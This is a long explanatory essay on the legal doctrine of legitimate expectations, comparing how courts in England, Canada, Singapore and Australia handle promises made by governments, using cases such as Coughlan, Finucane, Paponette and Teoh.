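In July 2022 the Transport Secretary, Grant Shapps, published the Jet Zero Strategy for bringing UK aviation to net zero by 2050. It relied on cleaner fuels, new aircraft and carbon pricing, and contained no direct limits on flying. The Climate Change Committee had repeatedly recommended managing demand. In April 2021 Shapps's officials advised him to present direct limits on flying as a last resort in the consultation, but he refused. Two campaign groups, Possible and the Group for Action on Leeds Bradford Airport, argued that he had consulted with a closed mind.

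In *Possible (The 10:10 Foundation) v Secretary of State for Transport* (High Court, 2025), Mrs Justice Lang found that Shapps had no duty to consult. No statute required it, although statutes do require consultation on some climate plans. Otherwise, she said, a duty arises from a clear promise to consult, from an established practice that amounts to such a promise, or, in exceptional cases, where failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair, usually to a defined group. She listed no separate rule for environmental policy. The campaigners had not argued for a legitimate expectation based on practice, but Lang accepted that transport ministers had consulted on aviation many times, though not consistently. The managers at GCHQ, by contrast, had consulted consistently.

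Shapps had chosen to consult, so he had to do it fairly, but he was free to choose the subject. Lang read the consultation as being about how to reach net zero without directly restricting demand. She thought it would have been "positively misleading" to ask about limits on flying when ministers had already formed a firm view against them. It might have been preferable to explain briefly why they had rejected limits, but leaving this out did not make the consultation unlawful.

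The campaigners lost on every ground, including their complaint that a later Transport Secretary, Mark Harper, reviewed the strategy in 2023 and kept it without consulting again. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Challenges to the Jet Zero Strategy grounded* explains that governments have no general duty to consult again on a policy they have already consulted on. Both groups sought permission to appeal, and the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Group for Action on Leeds Bradford Airport (claimant/applicant) v Secretary of State* (2025) gives 12 December 2025 as the hearing date.

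Under Lang's reasoning, a minister seems to benefit from making up his mind early. She had a fair point that consulting on an option with no prospect of success would waste people's time, and no court can make a minister open-minded. But much depended on how she described the objective. In the earlier case of *Medway*, the government had acted unlawfully by consulting on new airport capacity in South East England without including Gatwick, which was another way to meet the same objective. If the objective in 2022 was net zero aviation, limits on flying were also another way to meet it. They fell outside the consultation only because Lang treated freedom from such limits as part of the objective.

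The Martins had a similar problem when the Treasury consulted on trusts but not on the inheritance tax cap itself. A promise like the one in the 2003 White Paper makes it much harder for ministers to narrow the subject of the consultation, because they have already said what they will consult on.

### Canada: procedure only

Canadian courts have limited the doctrine to procedure and have refused to apply it to legislation at all. Under the Canada Assistance Plan, a federal statute, the federal government paid half of each province's eligible welfare spending, through agreements that either side could end on a year's notice. In 1990 it introduced a bill capping growth in its payments to three richer provinces at 5% a year for two years. British Columbia, one of the three, asked the courts whether it had a legitimate expectation that the federal government would not introduce such a bill without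 its consent. The province's Court of Appeal thought it did, but the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in 1991.

*The Spending Power* (Dunsmuir, 1991), a paper for Canada's Parliament, sets out the judges' reasoning. At most, British Columbia could have expected the federal government to consult it, but not to obtain its consent. Even that expectation could not help the province, because the rules of procedural fairness do not apply to making legislation. The judges thought parliamentary government "would be paralysed" if the doctrine could stop ministers from introducing a bill. They also relied on the principle that one government's undertakings do not bind the next.

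This is close to the English position in *Wheeler*, although Wheeler wanted to force ministers to introduce a bill and British Columbia wanted to stop them from introducing one. The Supreme Court of Canada later confirmed in *Authorson v. Canada (Attorney General)* that Canadians have no right to notice and a hearing to contest proposed legislation. A Canadian version of the Martins' claim would probably fail for this reason alone, since the inheritance tax change needed an Act.

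Legitimate expectations also protect only procedure when officials decide individual cases. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had worked illegally in Canada for 11 years and had four children there. She asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, and argued that Canada's ratification of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child created a legitimate expectation that officials would treat her children's interests as a primary consideration. Australia's highest court had accepted a related argument in *Teoh* (1995), but only as a reason to give the person a hearing. In *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected Baker's argument, saying that an expectation of a particular result may entitle a person to a fuller procedure but never to the result. Baker won anyway, because an immigration officer's notes gave an impression of bias and officials had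 given too little weight to her children's interests.

The Canadian rule is clear and easy to apply, but it can be hard on those who have already acted on a government's commitment. In the Ontario Divisional Court's *Hamilton-Wentworth (Regional Municipality) v. Ontario (Minister of Transportation)* (1991), the province had committed money to a highway and construction had begun. After an election, the new minister refused to fund it for environmental reasons. The municipality asked the court to order the funding, but the court held that the doctrine of legitimate expectations imposed no obligation on the government. English courts now allow a claimant in that position to argue for the money itself, although the argument often fails.

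## When a government may break a promise about the outcome

Since 1999 English courts have been willing to protect a promise of a result as well as a promise of a hearing. The court first looks for a clear promise, which must pass the *MFK* test, and a later decision that breaks it. The public body then gives its reason for the change, and the court judges whether that reason makes it fair to break the promise. Judges broadly agree on these steps but disagree about the last one, especially about how far a court should form its own view of fairness when an elected government has changed its mind.

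### A home for life

Pamela Coughlan became very severely disabled after a road accident in 1971. She lived at Newcourt Hospital in Devon, which the health authority wanted to close. In 1993 she and seven other patients agreed to move to Mardon House, a purpose-built NHS home in Exeter. According to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the patients had an assurance that it would be their "home for life". In 1998 the authority decided to close Mardon House too, because it had become too expensive to run.

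The law at the time was against Coughlan. In *Hargreaves* (1996), prisoners challenged the Home Secretary's new policy, which made them wait longer for home leave than the prison service had led them to expect. The Court of Appeal held that judges could interfere with the policy only if it was irrational, meaning that no reasonable authority could have adopted it. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* test, after a 1947 case. The court also rejected a more generous approach that Mr Justice Sedley had taken in a case about fishing licences, agreeing with the government's barrister that it was "heresy". By 1999 Sedley had joined the Court of Appeal, where he was one of the three judges who heard Coughlan's case.

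Lord Woolf, giving the court's judgment, described three ways in which a court might treat a promise or policy:

- The authority need only bear its earlier promise or policy in mind, giving it whatever weight it thinks right. The court intervenes only if the result is irrational. Lord Woolf put the prisoners' cases here.
- If the authority promised a fair step such as consultation, the court will insist on that step unless there is an overriding reason to omit it. The court judges for itself whether the reason is good enough.
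- If the authority promised a substantive benefit, the court decides whether breaking the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. It weighs fairness to the claimant against any overriding public interest.

The authority had promised Coughlan a substantive benefit, and she won her case. The promise mattered greatly to her, the authority had made it to only a few people, and keeping it would cost only money. The authority had not offered the patients anything equivalent. According to Legal Action Group, it had neither taken full account of its promise nor shown that a public interest overrode it.

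Lord Woolf's categories are less helpful in borderline cases. The prisoners in *Hargreaves* also wanted a substantive benefit, so the nature of the benefit cannot explain why they received only the weakest protection. A judge seems to need some idea of how much protection a promise deserves before choosing the category that provides it. Young calls the boundaries malleable at best, although the same article argues that it is fairly clear when a claimant in the core of the doctrine will succeed. Shortly after *Coughlan*, Lord Justice Laws said in *Begbie* that the irrationality cases and the abuse-of-power cases were not "hermetically sealed" from each other. In his view, how closely a court scrutinises a decision depends on the facts. This probably describes what judges do, but it gives a claimant little help in predicting the result.

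### Proportionality and the burden of proof

Laws thought "abuse of power" was too vague to decide cases with, so in *Nadarajah* (2005), an asylum case, he proposed that a public body could go back on a promise only if the law required it to, or if doing so was a proportionate response to a legitimate public aim. Judges use the proportionality test mainly in human rights cases. They usually ask whether a measure serves its aim, whether a less harmful measure would have done as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. On this approach, showing a saving would not have been enough for the health authority in *Coughlan*, which would also have had to explain why it could not find the money in a way that left eight disabled people in their home.

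The proposal was weak as precedent. Laws did not need it to decide *Nadarajah*. He returned to the subject in *Bhatt Murphy*, but *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* notes that the question did not arise on the facts there either. Other judges have since quoted him with approval, including Sir John Dyson in the Privy Council's *Francis Paponette and Others v The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* (2010), a case about the burden of proof.

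The claimants owned maxi-taxis, which are minibuses with up to 25 seats, and ran them from a stand on a public road in Port of Spain. In 1995 the government wanted them to move to a new transit centre called City Gate. The land belonged to the state bus company, which the owners regarded as a competitor. The owners agreed to move only after the transport minister assured them that the bus company would not control or manage them and that their own association would take over running the site within three months, or six at most. In 1997 the government made regulations that put the bus company in charge. Owners now needed a permit from the company, which had to be satisfied that they were "fit and proper" persons, and from August 2001 they paid it a dollar each time they drove out.

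The Trinidad and Tobago Court of Appeal found the assurances too vague, asking what "management" involved. The Privy Council disagreed. Dyson asked how the people who received the promise would reasonably have understood it. They had always run their own stand, so they would have understood that they could continue to do so. A promise can therefore be clear even if there is some doubt about exactly how much it covers.

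Dyson then divided the burden of proof. A claimant must prove a clear and unqualified promise, and must also prove reliance if using it to strengthen the case. After that, the authority must justify breaking the promise. The government of Trinidad and Tobago had missed the deadlines for filing evidence, and the affidavit it eventually got admitted did not explain why it had made the regulations. Its barrister asked the judges to infer that there must have been some public interest behind them. Dyson refused, because a court that drew that inference could draw it in every case, and no promise of a benefit would ever be enforceable.

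He added that an authority must take its promise into account when it decides whether to break it, and the government had not shown that it did. This modest duty helps because officials can forget what a predecessor promised, and it at least requires a minister to find out that the promise exists.

Lord Brown dissented. He thought the affidavit changed how the assurances should be read, because in it the official who handled the move said that nobody had guaranteed the owners control of the site. He also thought it lawful to charge a reasonable fee for using the site. The order to refund the bus company's share of the fees was worth about 8 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars, then close to £1 million. An English claimant generally would not have received money, but the owners did because the country's constitution protects property and the Privy Council treated the broken promise as a breach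 of that protection.

The government gave no reason in *Paponette*, so the majority did not have to decide how good a reason must be. The courts had to consider that question in a case from Northern Ireland, where the government gave several reasons.

### The promised inquiry into Patrick Finucane's murder

On 12 February 1989 gunmen broke into the Belfast home of Patrick Finucane, a solicitor, and shot him 14 times in front of his wife and three children. The gunmen were loyalist paramilitaries, who supported Northern Ireland's union with Britain. It later emerged that members of the security forces had colluded with them. His widow, Geraldine Finucane, campaigned for a public inquiry.

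In 2001 the British and Irish governments agreed, in talks at Weston Park in Staffordshire, to appoint a judge to examine several killings that involved alleged collusion. If the judge recommended a public inquiry, the relevant government would hold one. They appointed Peter Cory, a retired judge of the Supreme Court of Canada, and his letter of appointment repeated the assurance. In April 2004 he published his report and recommended an inquiry into Finucane's murder. In September the Northern Ireland Secretary told Mrs Finucane and the House of Commons that there would be one, under new legislation. Parliament passed the Inquiries Act the following year. Mrs Finucane objected that the Act let ministers restrict attendance and the disclosure of evidence, and years of negotiation followed without agreement.

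The Conservatives had said in their 2010 manifesto that there should be no more long and costly inquiries into Northern Ireland's past. After the election that May, the new coalition government consulted for two months on whether an inquiry into the murder was in the public interest. It listed six factors it would consider, including cost, delay, and the 2004 commitment itself. On 9 July 2011 a senior civil servant, Sir Jeremy Heywood, asked in an email whether the Prime Minister, David Cameron, seriously thought it right to "renege" on a clear commitment, and said that he himself could not think of an argument for doing so. Two days later ministers decided against an inquiry and instead asked a lawyer, Sir Desmond de Silva, to review the documents.

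Mrs Finucane lost on the promise in every court that heard her case, ending with the UK Supreme Court in *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019). The government did not press hard its argument that the promise had been unclear, and the judges rejected that argument. Ministers had repeated the promise several times between 2004 and 2008. Its only relevant condition was that Cory recommend an inquiry, and he had done so.

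The government's main argument was that Mrs Finucane had not relied on the promise to her detriment. Lord Kerr, with whom the other judges agreed, said that this could matter only if the government had promised a substantive benefit. He called the promise to hold an inquiry a policy statement about procedure, which ministers had made to the world at large as well as to her. He said he would not have required detrimental reliance for a substantive benefit either, although he did not need to decide the point.

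Kerr held that a promise will be difficult to enforce where political issues overtake it and the government decides, in good faith and on genuine policy grounds, not to keep it. Mrs Finucane argued that the consultation had been a sham and that Cameron had imposed a conclusion he had already reached. Kerr accepted that the Prime Minister had played an important and perhaps controlling part, but saw nothing improper in that because the decision was of "considerable political importance". He found no evidence that the outcome had been fixed in advance.

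In *Paponette*, ministers could not show that they had even noticed they were breaking a promise. The government's paperwork helped its case in *Finucane*, because the promise came first on a published list of things to consider. A well-advised minister can satisfy this part of the law without giving the promise much weight.

Mrs Finucane did win a declaration that there had still been no investigation that met the requirements of Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 protects the right to life and requires the state to investigate effectively when its agents may have been involved in a death. De Silva had seen more documents than any earlier investigator and concluded that state employees "actively furthered and facilitated" the murder. But he could not compel witnesses, nobody cross-examined the people he met, and he never interviewed one of the army handlers of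 an informer involved in the case. The judges left it to the government to decide what form an adequate investigation should take.

Ministers justified breaking the promise partly by arguing that a quicker, paper-based review would better establish the truth. Mrs Finucane's lawyers cited Article 2 to support her argument that the government should keep its promise, but Kerr dealt with the two issues separately. He could have asked whether the review was an adequate substitute for what ministers had promised, and his findings on Article 2 suggest that it was not.

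The handling of the other cases also counted in her favour. Glasson (2019), a barrister commenting on the judgment, notes that Cory had recommended inquiries in five of the six cases he examined, and that inquiries followed into the deaths of Rosemary Nelson, Billy Wright and Robert Hamill. Ireland set up a tribunal on the killing of two police officers. Finucane's was therefore the only one of the five without an inquiry, and under Williams's division of the doctrine her complaint looks as much about equal treatment as about a broken promise.

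Mrs Finucane eventually gained more from the human rights argument than from the promise. A High Court judge in Northern Ireland later declared that there had still been no compliant inquiry, ordered the Northern Ireland Secretary to reconsider without delay, and awarded damages under the Human Rights Act (Judiciary NI, 2025). In September 2024 the government announced a public inquiry, 20 years after it first told Mrs Finucane that she would have one.

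### How much room for politics?

The judges in *Finucane* drew on remarks by Laws in *Begbie* and *Nadarajah*. Laws thought a court should examine a decision less closely the further it lies in the "macro-political field", where governments act on broad views of the public interest and a court is less likely to find a true abuse of power. In *Nadarajah* he listed features that make a promise harder to break, such as a specific audience or reliance by the claimant, and said that a claimant faces a "steeper climb" against wide-ranging policy. He described all of these as pointers rather than rules.

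A financial crisis is an easy example. In early 2009 the government of Trinidad and Tobago gave assurances of support to Colonial Life, a large insurer in serious financial difficulty. After an election in May 2010, policyholders complained that the new government had not honoured those assurances. They won in the High Court but lost on appeal, and the Privy Council rejected their claim in *The United Policyholders Group and Others v The Attorney General* (2016). Enforcing the assurances would have required a court to decide how much public money should go to one group of savers during the crisis, with little ability to judge what else the money was needed for.

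*Finucane* fits the description less well, since it concerned one murder and one inquiry. The inquiry's cost was very unlikely to change the course of government policy, and Cory had already considered whether an inquiry was needed. The matter was macro-political mostly because it was sensitive. Mr Justice Stephens, who heard the case first, had classed the decision this way partly because ministers were weighing political developments in Northern Ireland and the pressure on public finances. Almost any controversial promise could qualify on that basis, and a Prime Minister's involvement would tend to strengthen the government's case. Judges would do better to ask what the court would have to decide to enforce the promise. In *United Policyholders* that decision involves a national budget, while in *Finucane* it involves an inquiry of a kind that the government had already held for three other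 families.

However, Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Finucane — I*, a constitutional law blog post, defends the outcome because a public inquiry, unlike an ordinary hearing, is a long and expensive process in a politically sensitive area. A court that ordered one automatically because the promise concerned procedure would have ignored those consequences. That is a good reason to let the government explain itself, but it does not settle how closely the court should examine the explanation.

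### Whether reliance should matter

Lord Carnwath gave the strictest account of reliance in *United Policyholders*. He said a court would hold an authority to a promise of a benefit if the authority had made it to an identifiable person or group, either in return for something they did or where they had acted on it to their detriment. He had in mind breach of contract and estoppel, the rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that another party relied on to their detriment. The requirement has the advantage of separating people whom a broken promise has left worse off from people who are merely disappointed, and it limits the number of possible claimants when a minister speaks to the whole country.

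In *Finucane*, Kerr answered that the doctrine rests on good administration, and that authorities do not administer well if they can drop promises "at whim" whenever nobody can show a tangible loss. Joanna Bell, an academic lawyer quoted in Public Law for Everyone, had made a related objection to Carnwath's test. Some people cannot afford to spend money in reliance on a promise, but they may still suffer a moral harm when an authority breaks it without good reason. A rule that required reliance would best protect those with resources to spend.

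In *Finucane*, Carnwath agreed that he might have stated his test too narrowly. He said he now inclined to Lord Hoffmann's view in *Bancoult (No 2)* that reliance is relevant to whether breaking a promise is an abuse of power, but is not essential. Neither judge was deciding the point, so a later court could still reopen it.

It seems better to treat reliance as one factor among several, because a court can then count a real loss without ignoring everyone else. The difference may be small in practice, as Carnwath himself suggested. Coughlan won after agreeing to leave one hospital because of what officials told her about the next, and the maxi-taxi owners won after giving up a free stand on a public road. Mrs Finucane had an equally clear promise but had not changed her position in a comparable way, and she lost. Reliance is also not enough without a promise, so the developers in *Solar Century*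 lost even though they had invested in solar farms.

### Fairness or rationality

A more basic disagreement concerns the standard a judge should apply. The case for the irrationality standard is that weighing a promise against the public interest is the job of elected politicians. A judge hears from two parties, usually on written evidence, and sees little of the other demands on the same budget. If the health authority had to keep Mardon House open, other patients, who were not in court, would presumably have gone without something.

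The main difficulty with this view is that it makes the promise almost irrelevant. An irrational decision is unlawful whether or not the authority promised anything. If a claimant with a clear promise can succeed only by proving irrationality, the promise is only one more factor that a reasonable authority would have considered. In a passage of *Bhatt Murphy* that Kerr quoted, Laws said that any change of policy is open to review for irrationality, but a breach of a substantive legitimate expectation is judged by a "much more rigorous standard", based on the court's own view of what fairness requires.

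Kerr appeared to accept this, saying that an authority may not depart from a clear undertaking unless doing so is shown to be fair, and that "the court is the arbiter of fairness". But in assessing the government's reasons, he asked only whether they were genuine and whether ministers had acted in good faith. Stephens had found that the reasons were overriding "as far as the decision maker was concerned", which comes close to letting ministers decide whether their own reasons are good enough. Kerr did not set out the value of the promise to Mrs Finucane and explain why cost and delay outweighed it.

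Kerr's description of the promise as procedural makes this harder to understand. Under Lord Woolf's scheme, a court judges for itself whether there is an adequate reason for withholding a promised procedure. Calling the inquiry a procedure should therefore have led to closer scrutiny, but Kerr applied less. *Public Law for Everyone* defends the result but criticises him for bringing in considerations from the substantive cases without acknowledging it.

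The burden of proof also shifted to the claimant. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Mrs Finucane lost because she "has not shown" bad faith or a lack of genuine policy grounds, whereas under *Paponette* the government had to justify itself. The two can be reconciled up to a point. The government had given its reasons, with evidence, and a claimant who alleges that official reasons are a pretence should have to prove something so serious. But showing that the reasons are genuine is not enough to justify the decision, because ministers can be sincere and still treat someone unfairly.

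The most defensible reading is probably that courts apply one standard, fairness, with varying intensity. When the claimant belongs to a small group and keeping the promise would mainly cost money, as in *Coughlan*, judges decide for themselves whether the government's reasons justify breaking it. When the decision is highly political, they largely accept the government's own assessment, and the test becomes hard to distinguish from rationality review.

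### Whether a promise can bind the next government

In Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal, Mr Justice Deeny objected to Mrs Finucane's claim. He thought it would be "unconstitutional" for a court to tell a new government that it could not depart from its predecessor's promise, unless a defined group had acted on the promise to their detriment. He compared that requirement to consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange under a contract. The objection has obvious force. Voters who replace a government expect different policies, and ministers who know they are about to lose office should not be able to bind the next government through announcements.

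But later governments inherit many commitments that they did not choose. They must honour their predecessors' contracts and apply existing statutes until Parliament changes them. A maxi-taxi owner in Port of Spain dealt with the transport minister as the holder of an office, and would not have expected the assurance to lapse when the minister left. In *Paponette*, the Privy Council held a new government to its predecessor's promise. The government changed within days of the move to City Gate, and the new administration brought in the bus company, but the Privy Council did not treat the election as an excuse. Under Deeny's exception, the owners would probably have won in any case, since they were a defined group and had moved.

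The doctrine also constrains a new government less than the word "bind" implies. The maxi-taxi owners' own barrister accepted that the promise would hold only until a material change of circumstances. Dyson noted that some promises are meant to lapse after a limited or reasonable time. A government can usually change course if it considers the promise and gives a good enough public reason, and a policy on which it has just won an election may well be one. The Canadian Supreme Court's concern about paralysing parliamentary government does not apply to administrative decisions of this kind.

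An election is a weaker reason for breaking a promise when the promise is specific and the new policy is general. In their 2010 manifesto, the Conservatives opposed long-running and costly inquiries, but they did not tell voters that they would refuse one to a family to whom ministers had already promised it. The courts in *Finucane* rightly asked whether ministers had kept an open mind and decided the case individually, and accepted that they had.

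### Policies that are still in force

Changing a policy is different from ignoring one that is still in force. Officials must follow a current policy unless they have a good reason not to, even if no one has promised the people it affects that it will last.

The leading case is *Lumba* (2011), which concerned foreign prisoners whom the Home Office wanted to deport after they had served their sentences. Its published policy favoured releasing them until deportation, but from April 2006 until September 2008 officials applied a secret policy of detaining nearly all of them. The UK Supreme Court held by a majority that the detention was unlawful. Lord Dyson, who had written the *Paponette* judgment three months earlier, said that an authority must follow its published policy, rather than a different unpublished one, unless it has good reasons not to. The claimants received nominal damages of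 £1 because the Home Office would have detained them even if it had applied the published policy.

In *Mandalia* (2015), as in *Rashid*, the claimant had not known about the policy. He was an Indian student who applied to extend his visa and had to show that he had held enough money for 28 consecutive days. His bank statement covered only 22. Internal instructions required caseworkers to ask for missing evidence before refusing an application like his, but the caseworker refused it without asking. The UK Supreme Court ruled in the student's favour. Lord Wilson thought it a strain to apply the idea of legitimate expectation to a man who learned of the instructions only after his application was refused. He based the student's right on a separate but related principle, that officials should apply their policies consistently.

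This separate principle is easier to defend than *Coughlan*. A judge who enforces a current policy holds officials to the government's own view of the public interest and need not weigh that view against anything else. The principle also avoids the objection about later governments, since any minister who dislikes the policy can replace it. But that power also limits what a claimant can gain. The student could insist that officials apply the instructions in force when they decided his application, but not that the government keep those instructions for the next student.

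Changing a policy can still be unfair to people who are already relying on it. Lord Justice Sedley said in *Bhatt Murphy* that people who benefit from a policy cannot expect it to stay the same, but can expect the authority to apply it to them fairly and not to change it in a way that unfairly frustrates their legitimate reliance. This leaves some room for transitional arrangements, such as letting people finish a process they began under the old rules.

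### Singapore's caution

Singapore inherited English administrative law but has not fully accepted the protection of substantive expectations. In *Chiu Teng* (2013), a property developer argued unsuccessfully that the Singapore Land Authority had to calculate a payment in line with its published statements. The High Court judge, Tay Yong Kwang, accepted that a court could protect such an expectation, but only under strict conditions. Among other things, the claimant must have relied on the statement and suffered a detriment, which English judges do not require.

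Three years later the Court of Appeal, Singapore's highest court, declined to confirm even this limited version. *SGB Starkstrom* (2016) arose from an employer's dispute over compensation for an injured worker. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon pointed out that Singapore's courts review whether a decision is lawful and leave its merits to the executive. A judge would have to assess those merits to decide whether a public interest is strong enough to override a promise. He thought this would significantly change the separation of powers. He left the question for a case where the outcome depended on it, because the employer would have lost even under the English approach.

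Menon's concern applies directly to *Coughlan*, where the judges decided that a financial saving did not justify the unfairness. It applies much less to *Finucane*, where they hardly weighed the government's reasons. A court in Singapore would probably also have rejected Mrs Finucane's claim based on the promise. The two systems are more likely to differ over a claimant like Coughlan, who belonged to a group of eight, had moved house because of what officials told her, and wanted only to stay where she was.

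## International commitments in domestic courts

The promises in the cases so far came from ministers and officials speaking to people at home. A government makes a treaty with other governments. Although courts in the UK and Australia do not normally enforce an unincorporated treaty, lawyers have argued that ratifying one can create a legitimate expectation. The argument has four premises:

1. A government that ratifies a treaty states that it will do what the treaty requires.
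2. It makes this statement to its own people as well as to other states.
3. People can therefore reasonably expect officials to follow the treaty, unless the government or the legislature has indicated otherwise.
4. An official who intends to depart from a reasonable expectation must first tell the people affected and hear them.

In Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Teoh (1995), the High Court of Australia held that ratifying a treaty can create a legitimate expectation that officials will act consistently with it, even if the treaty has not been incorporated into domestic law. Officials may still depart from the treaty, but they must first give the people affected a chance to be heard. The case concerned the proposed deportation of a man convicted of importing heroin, whose household included seven children.

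### Teoh

Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian citizen, came to Australia in May 1988. Two months later he married Jean Lim, an Australian who had been his late brother's partner. She had four children, and the couple had three more. In November 1990, while his application for permanent residence was pending, a court sentenced Teoh to six years in prison for importing and possessing heroin. The judge accepted that his wife's addiction had contributed to his crimes.

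Immigration officials refused the application because their policy required applicants to be of good character. Teoh's wife and mother-in-law wrote in support of a review, and his mother-in-law said that only he could keep the family together. The review panel accepted that the family faced "a very bleak and difficult future" but did not think this justified waiving the policy. In July 1991 an official acting for the minister adopted the panel's recommendation, and another later ordered Teoh's deportation.

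Australia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in December 1990, but Parliament had not incorporated it into domestic law. Article 3 makes children's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning them. Nobody had mentioned the convention to the officials, and it first came up in Teoh's appeal to the Federal Court. Two of the three judges held that the official should have commissioned reports on the children's welfare.

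In the High Court of Australia's *Minister of State for Immigration & Ethnic Affairs v Ah Hin Teoh* (1995), four of the five judges ruled for Teoh, so the minister had to reconsider his application. Chief Justice Mason and Justice Deane said that ratification was a positive statement "to the world and to the Australian people" that the government and its agencies would act in accordance with the convention, not "a merely platitudinous or ineffectual act". They said this was an adequate basis for a legitimate expectation, absent statutory or executive indications to the contrary.

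The two judges limited the expectation to procedure. They thought that requiring reports on the children would bring the convention into domestic law "by the back door". The official could lawfully have put Teoh's crimes first if she had told the family that she did not intend to treat the children's interests as a primary consideration and had let them argue against it. She had not done so. The panel had started from the character policy and asked whether the family's hardship justified an exception, whereas the convention required officials to start from the children's interests and ask whether anything outweighed them.

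Neither Teoh nor his children needed to have heard of the convention. Justice Toohey, who agreed with Mason and Deane, said the test was what people might reasonably expect from the government's undertaking. He said a person's actual state of mind was a particularly unsuitable test for something as general as a treaty. This stretches the word "expectation", as the English courts did in *Rashid* when they protected a man who had never heard of the policy that covered him. This approach is easier to defend as a way to make officials open about the standards they apply than as a way to spare people disappointment.

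Only three of the five judges relied mainly on ratification. Justice Gaudron reached the same result but thought the convention was only of subsidiary significance. The children were Australian citizens, and in her view any reasonable person would assume that officials treat a child's interests as a primary consideration. She thought ratification tended to confirm that assumption, but added that a treaty at odds with the community's values might not create an expectation.

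### The dissent

Justice McHugh thought that Australia, in ratifying the convention, had given undertakings only to the other parties, and that it was for Parliament to decide how they would take effect domestically. He also objected that a person "cannot lose an expectation that he or she does not hold". The majority's view required an official to warn Teoh that she would not apply a rule, even though it did not bind her, she had not promised to apply it, and he had never heard of it. McHugh called this "strange, almost comic", particularly as the official could then disregard whatever the family said in reply.

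He also worried about the number of treaties. Australia was a party to about 900, and Parliament had enacted only a small percentage of them. If officials had to follow every relevant treaty or announce that they would not, ministers would in effect amend the law by ratifying one. Many treaties also set goals for states to reach over years, so it is unreasonable to expect immediate compliance. Toohey replied that any one convention would generally affect particular officials, who would often have no great difficulty with it. That seems right for an immigration department and a convention on children, but less so for a treaty that affects most of what a government does.

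McHugh's point about the audience depends on the kind of treaty. Elizabeth Evatt, a former chief judge of Australia's Family Court, argued that most treaties create mutual obligations between states, whereas a human rights treaty governs how each state treats the people in its territory. If a state breaks it, those people suffer more than the other states do. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Legislation Committee's *Administrative decisions (effect of international instruments) bill 1995* (1995) records her evidence. Her distinction is a good defence of *Teoh*, but it limits the decision to treaties that say how officials should treat individuals.

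### Whether a government can disclaim its treaties

The Australian government responded within five weeks. On 10 May 1995 the Foreign Minister, Gareth Evans, and the Attorney-General, Michael Lavarch, said in a joint statement that entering a treaty "is not reason for raising any expectation" that officials would act in accordance with it. They meant this to cover both existing and future treaties. They also said the government remained fully committed to observing its treaty obligations.

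In June they introduced a bill to put the matter beyond doubt, backdated to the day of the statement. Under the bill, a treaty would create no expectation that officials would follow it, or that they would grant a hearing if they did not. The bill never became law. A new government issued its own statement in February 1997 and introduced another bill that June, but the Senate did not pass it before the 1998 election. The Senate Scrutiny of Bills Committee's *Scrutiny of Bills Alert Digest No. 17 of 1999* (1999) notes that the government reintroduced the same text in October 1999. The lower house passed it in May 2000, according to Human Rights Watch (2001), which opposed the bill. The Senate adjourned its debate in April 2001, and that bill lapsed too. South Australia, however, passed its own Act in 1995, as Lacey (2001) records in *In the Wake of Teoh*.

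No federal bill passed, so much depended on whether the ministers' statements were effective on their own. Mason and Deane had allowed for "executive indications to the contrary". The Senate Legal and Constitutional Legislation Committee thought the 1995 statement was such an indication, a later and inconsistent policy that removed any expectation. Margaret Allars, a law professor at the University of Sydney, doubted that such a general statement could be as effective as one about a particular convention. The 1995 statement did not list the treaties it covered or identify the earlier policy statements it was meant to override. In *Ram* (1996), a Federal Court case that Lacey discusses, Justice Hill suggested that the High Court had in mind statements made when Australia entered a treaty, not years afterwards.

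The committee seems to have the better argument when an expectation rests on ratification alone. If ratification matters because of what a reasonable person would infer from it, a public warning against drawing that inference must matter too. Claimants could hardly object that they never saw the warning, since *Teoh* does not require them to have seen the treaty. Hill's point about timing is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the doctrine, which lets governments change their policies for the future. Gaudron's version of the expectation would be harder to disclaim, because a press release does not change what people assume about the treatment of children.

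However, a general disclaimer should not cancel a specific assurance. Anthony Morris, a barrister, gave the committee the example of a government that tells businesses its decisions will comply with a trade agreement. Those businesses would be relying on what ministers told them rather than on ratification, but he thought the 1995 bill was broad enough to defeat their claim too.

The disclaimers also drew political criticism. Chris Sidoti, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, pointed out that the government let people complain to international committees about breaches of human rights treaties while telling them at home that they could not expect officials to take those treaties into account. According to the 1995 case note *Minister for Immigration v Ah Hin Teoh*, the first disclaimer showed that the government's professed commitment to human rights was "mere rhetoric".

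### How the High Court moved away from Teoh

In *Re Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs; Ex parte Lam* (2003), the High Court of Australia did much of what the bills had failed to do. The claimant had come from Vietnam as a refugee at 13 and later received an eight-year sentence for trafficking heroin. In November 2000 the immigration department wrote to him, citing the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and asked for contact details for his two children's carers so that it could speak to them about how his deportation might affect the children. It never contacted them, and the minister cancelled his visa.

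Lam argued that the department should have told him about its change of plan. All five judges disagreed. Officials had already quoted a carer's letter supporting him to the minister, and he could not identify anything that further contact would have added. Chief Justice Gleeson said that the law aims to avoid "practical injustice", and that a disappointed expectation does not establish it. Teoh might have had trouble meeting this test, because his family had already described their hardship at length, but he could still have said that nobody had let them argue about how much weight that hardship should carry.

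McHugh, now in the majority, wrote a joint judgment with Justice Gummow that criticised *Teoh* directly, although the minister's barrister, Stephen Gageler, had not attacked it. They accepted that if people arrive at a football ground with the entrance fee, a court can infer that they expect to be let in. But they thought it quite different to treat the ratification of any convention as a message to the Australian people, whether or not the public had noticed it.

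They preferred the earlier case of *Haoucher* (1990), in which the minister had told Parliament that he would follow a tribunal's recommendations on deporting offenders unless there were exceptional circumstances and strong evidence for doing otherwise. The High Court held that the minister had to tell the offender what these were and let him respond. The minister's statement concerned the power he was using, whereas the convention did not mention deportation decisions under Australia's Migration Act.

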